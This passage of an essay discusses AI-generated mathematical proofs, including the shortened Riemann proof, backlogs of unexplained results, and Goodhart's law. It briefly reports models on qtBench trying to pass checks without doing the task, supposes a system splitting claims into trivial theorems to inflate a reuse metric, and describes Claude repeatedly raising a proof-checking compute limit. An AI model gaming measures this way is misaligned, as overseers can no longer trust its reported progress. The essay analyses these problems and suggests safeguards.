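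After the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, AI did further work to shorten it. On 25 November, five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to produce two much shorter versions of the 17-million-line original, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). One has about 300,000 lines and aims to be readable, and the other has 76,000. Lean makes this editing safe because it can recheck the whole proof after every cut. The original was evidently much longer than the mathematics required, as Levent Alpöge acknowledged.

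A shorter computer proof still isn't an explanation. Michael Rubinstein, who had independently checked the proof, has been writing an explanation with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini. His second draft is 265 pages long and incomplete, because several intermediate results still lack proofs that people can readily follow. He breaks the main argument into 15 steps, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*. A central idea is to construct objects that are highly divisible but limited in size. In the simplest example of how these properties conflict, a whole number between −1,000 and 1,000 that is divisible by 1,024 must be zero.

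Others have turned the Lean code into ordinary mathematical writing. One account is 1,687 pages long, and another, by Bartosz Naskręcki, is 1,155. AI did much of the work on both, and nobody has independently reviewed either in full. A mathematician reading ten pages a day would need 169 days to finish the longer one.

The most informative follow-up came on 29 November, when the start-up Axiom Math extended the method to Dedekind zeta functions for two families of larger number systems. These functions play the same role in those systems as the Riemann zeta function does for whole numbers. The Lean proof assumes three outside theorems, and someone still has to confirm that their formal versions match the published ones. Even so, one AI-assisted proof had led to another in nine days, long before mathematicians fully understood the first.

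This is evidence that a result can be usable before people digest it. It provides little information about *k*, because extending a theorem about the Riemann zeta function to its closest relatives is an obvious next step. It would be more impressive if an AI system studied the proof and asked a good question that specialists had not considered.

### Proofs that pile up

Tao warns that proofs are going from scarce to abundant, with a backlog forming at each stage of his pipeline. Proofs will arrive faster than people can verify them, verified proofs faster than anyone can write them up clearly, and readable papers faster than volunteers can referee them. Lean can clear the verification backlog but not the other two.

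The later queues can be long even for a handful of results in a narrow field. Cainelli and colleagues are specialists who chose their own problems and received ten solutions they consider genuine. They still say they cannot digest all the material, which is poorly written, and plan to share it with other researchers. They also want people to understand these solutions before building on them, which would keep research from moving faster than people can read.

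Even commentators have struggled to keep up with AI's progress. Baker (2026) writes in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* that he was preparing to write about AI when Claude formalized Fermat's Last Theorem, and was preparing again a week later when OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

Tao suggests that authors should publish a result only if they could give a clear, expert-level talk on it, and that mathematicians should treat a proof nobody can explain as incomplete, even if a computer has verified it. By that standard, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was incomplete when Axiom extended it.

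On 11 September, three days after OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes result, 25 Fields Medallists issued a declaration that brought the concern about understanding to a wider audience. Tao (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, writes that the declaration grew out of a week of discussions and was too urgent for wider consultation. More than 7,000 people signed it within about a week. The medallists accept that AI can solve major problems in many fields, but they object that companies rush to announce solutions without isolating the new ideas or properly crediting earlier work.

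The medallists call problem solving "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In a passage that Mint quotes, they warn that mass-producing true-or-false statements "could destroy fertile ground instead of breathing life into new ideas". They argue that AI's ideas will never become fully alive unless mathematicians are willing to develop them.

Bessis explains that mathematicians might be unwilling to tidy up a formalization because the profession rewards whoever proves or formalizes a theorem first, which leaves little credit for later work. He says this is why nobody had an incentive to turn Math Inc.'s formalization of Maryna Viazovska's theorem into good library code.

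The Riemann hypothesis is a partial counterexample to the prediction, since several people began explaining the proof within days. But it is the most famous problem in mathematics, so anyone who explains the proof will get plenty of attention. The 372 families of results in OpenAI's October release are a better test. In a few years, researchers could count the families that mathematicians have explained in talks, simplified or used in other work.

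### When a measure becomes a target

Tao connects the flood of proofs to Goodhart's law, often stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." He thinks AI is especially likely to cause this problem because generative models are good at producing output that looks satisfactory but lacks underlying quality, and AI companies earn money and attention from achievements that are easy to count.

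Suppose that in the past every 100 solved problems gave mathematicians 60 methods they could use elsewhere. A historian could then have estimated the number of new methods by counting solved problems. If AI now solves 1,000 problems but people learn only 100 new methods from them, mathematics has still gained more than before, but using the old ratio would give an estimate of 600 new methods, six times the actual number.

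The same thing could happen to any estimate of *R*. Suppose a company measured *u* by the share of an AI system's theorems that later theorems use. The system could turn each of ten inline claims in a proof into a separate theorem that the main proof uses once. The company would then count ten more reused results, although the system had proved nothing new.

Ilin and Nugent saw a milder version of this problem in the part of their project where the agents' goal was to shorten the code without breaking it. The agents removed real redundancy, but code length was only loosely related to what the reviewer wanted. The cheating on qtBench was more serious because the models tried to pass the checks without doing the task.

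One precaution is to reward a system on one measure and judge it on another that it has no access to. Ilin and Nugent recommend asking an expert to review the definitions and theorem statements after a proof passes Lean, then measuring how well the system responds to the review. Their own review of 5,000 lines took a week, but an expert could review a random sample instead.

### Whether machines need anyone to understand

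Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, expects the medallists' objections to become less convincing over time. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), he agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding has always changed. Mathematicians already accept the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages, more than any one of them can fully absorb. A community might interpret AI's results in the same way, with no single person understanding everything.

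One can argue that an AI-run line of research needs no human understanding. Once Lean has accepted a theorem, any system that can state and find it can use it. Ilin and Nugent concede that code with too many narrow lemmas to be a good addition to Mathlib could still be useful in a repository that agents search. Bessis expects formal mathematics to split into a layer that people understand and another that they only know to be correct.

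A machine can use a proof before people understand it, as this argument says, but disorganized code makes the machine's work more expensive. Ilin and Nugent estimate that Claude's work on their project would have cost about $13,000 at public prices, including about $10,000 for rereading text such as Lean files and nearby library code. If duplicate definitions doubled the amount an agent had to read at each step, the cost of rereading would roughly double.

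Poor organisation also made the proofs worse. Claude's arguments were much cleaner when they used only Mathlib's definitions than when they relied on Claude's own. At one point Claude kept raising the computing limit for checking difficult proofs. When one of the researchers insisted on the normal limit, the number of gaps in the project rose from 3 to 24. Claude recovered partly by splitting long proofs into named lemmas, a kind of order that a human reader would also have wanted.

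The problem could grow with scale. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), Claude's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem has about 14 million lines, about six times as many as Mathlib. Asher and Pellegrino left it out of their study because such projects were too expensive to build and analyse. Tao adds that AI models learned mathematics from theories that people had spent centuries reorganising. A growing body of disorganised proofs might be much worse training material for later models.

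Machines may therefore need something like digestion, whether or not people take part. AI shortened the Riemann proof to 76,000 lines, which suggests that it can do some of that work when people ask. Researchers could test how much this helps by giving one group of agents the original proof and another the short version, then asking both to extend it to Dedekind zeta functions without access to Axiom's solution or any human explanation. If the second group succeeded more often or with less computation, the difference would show how much *u* depends on good organisation even when no person has to understand the result.
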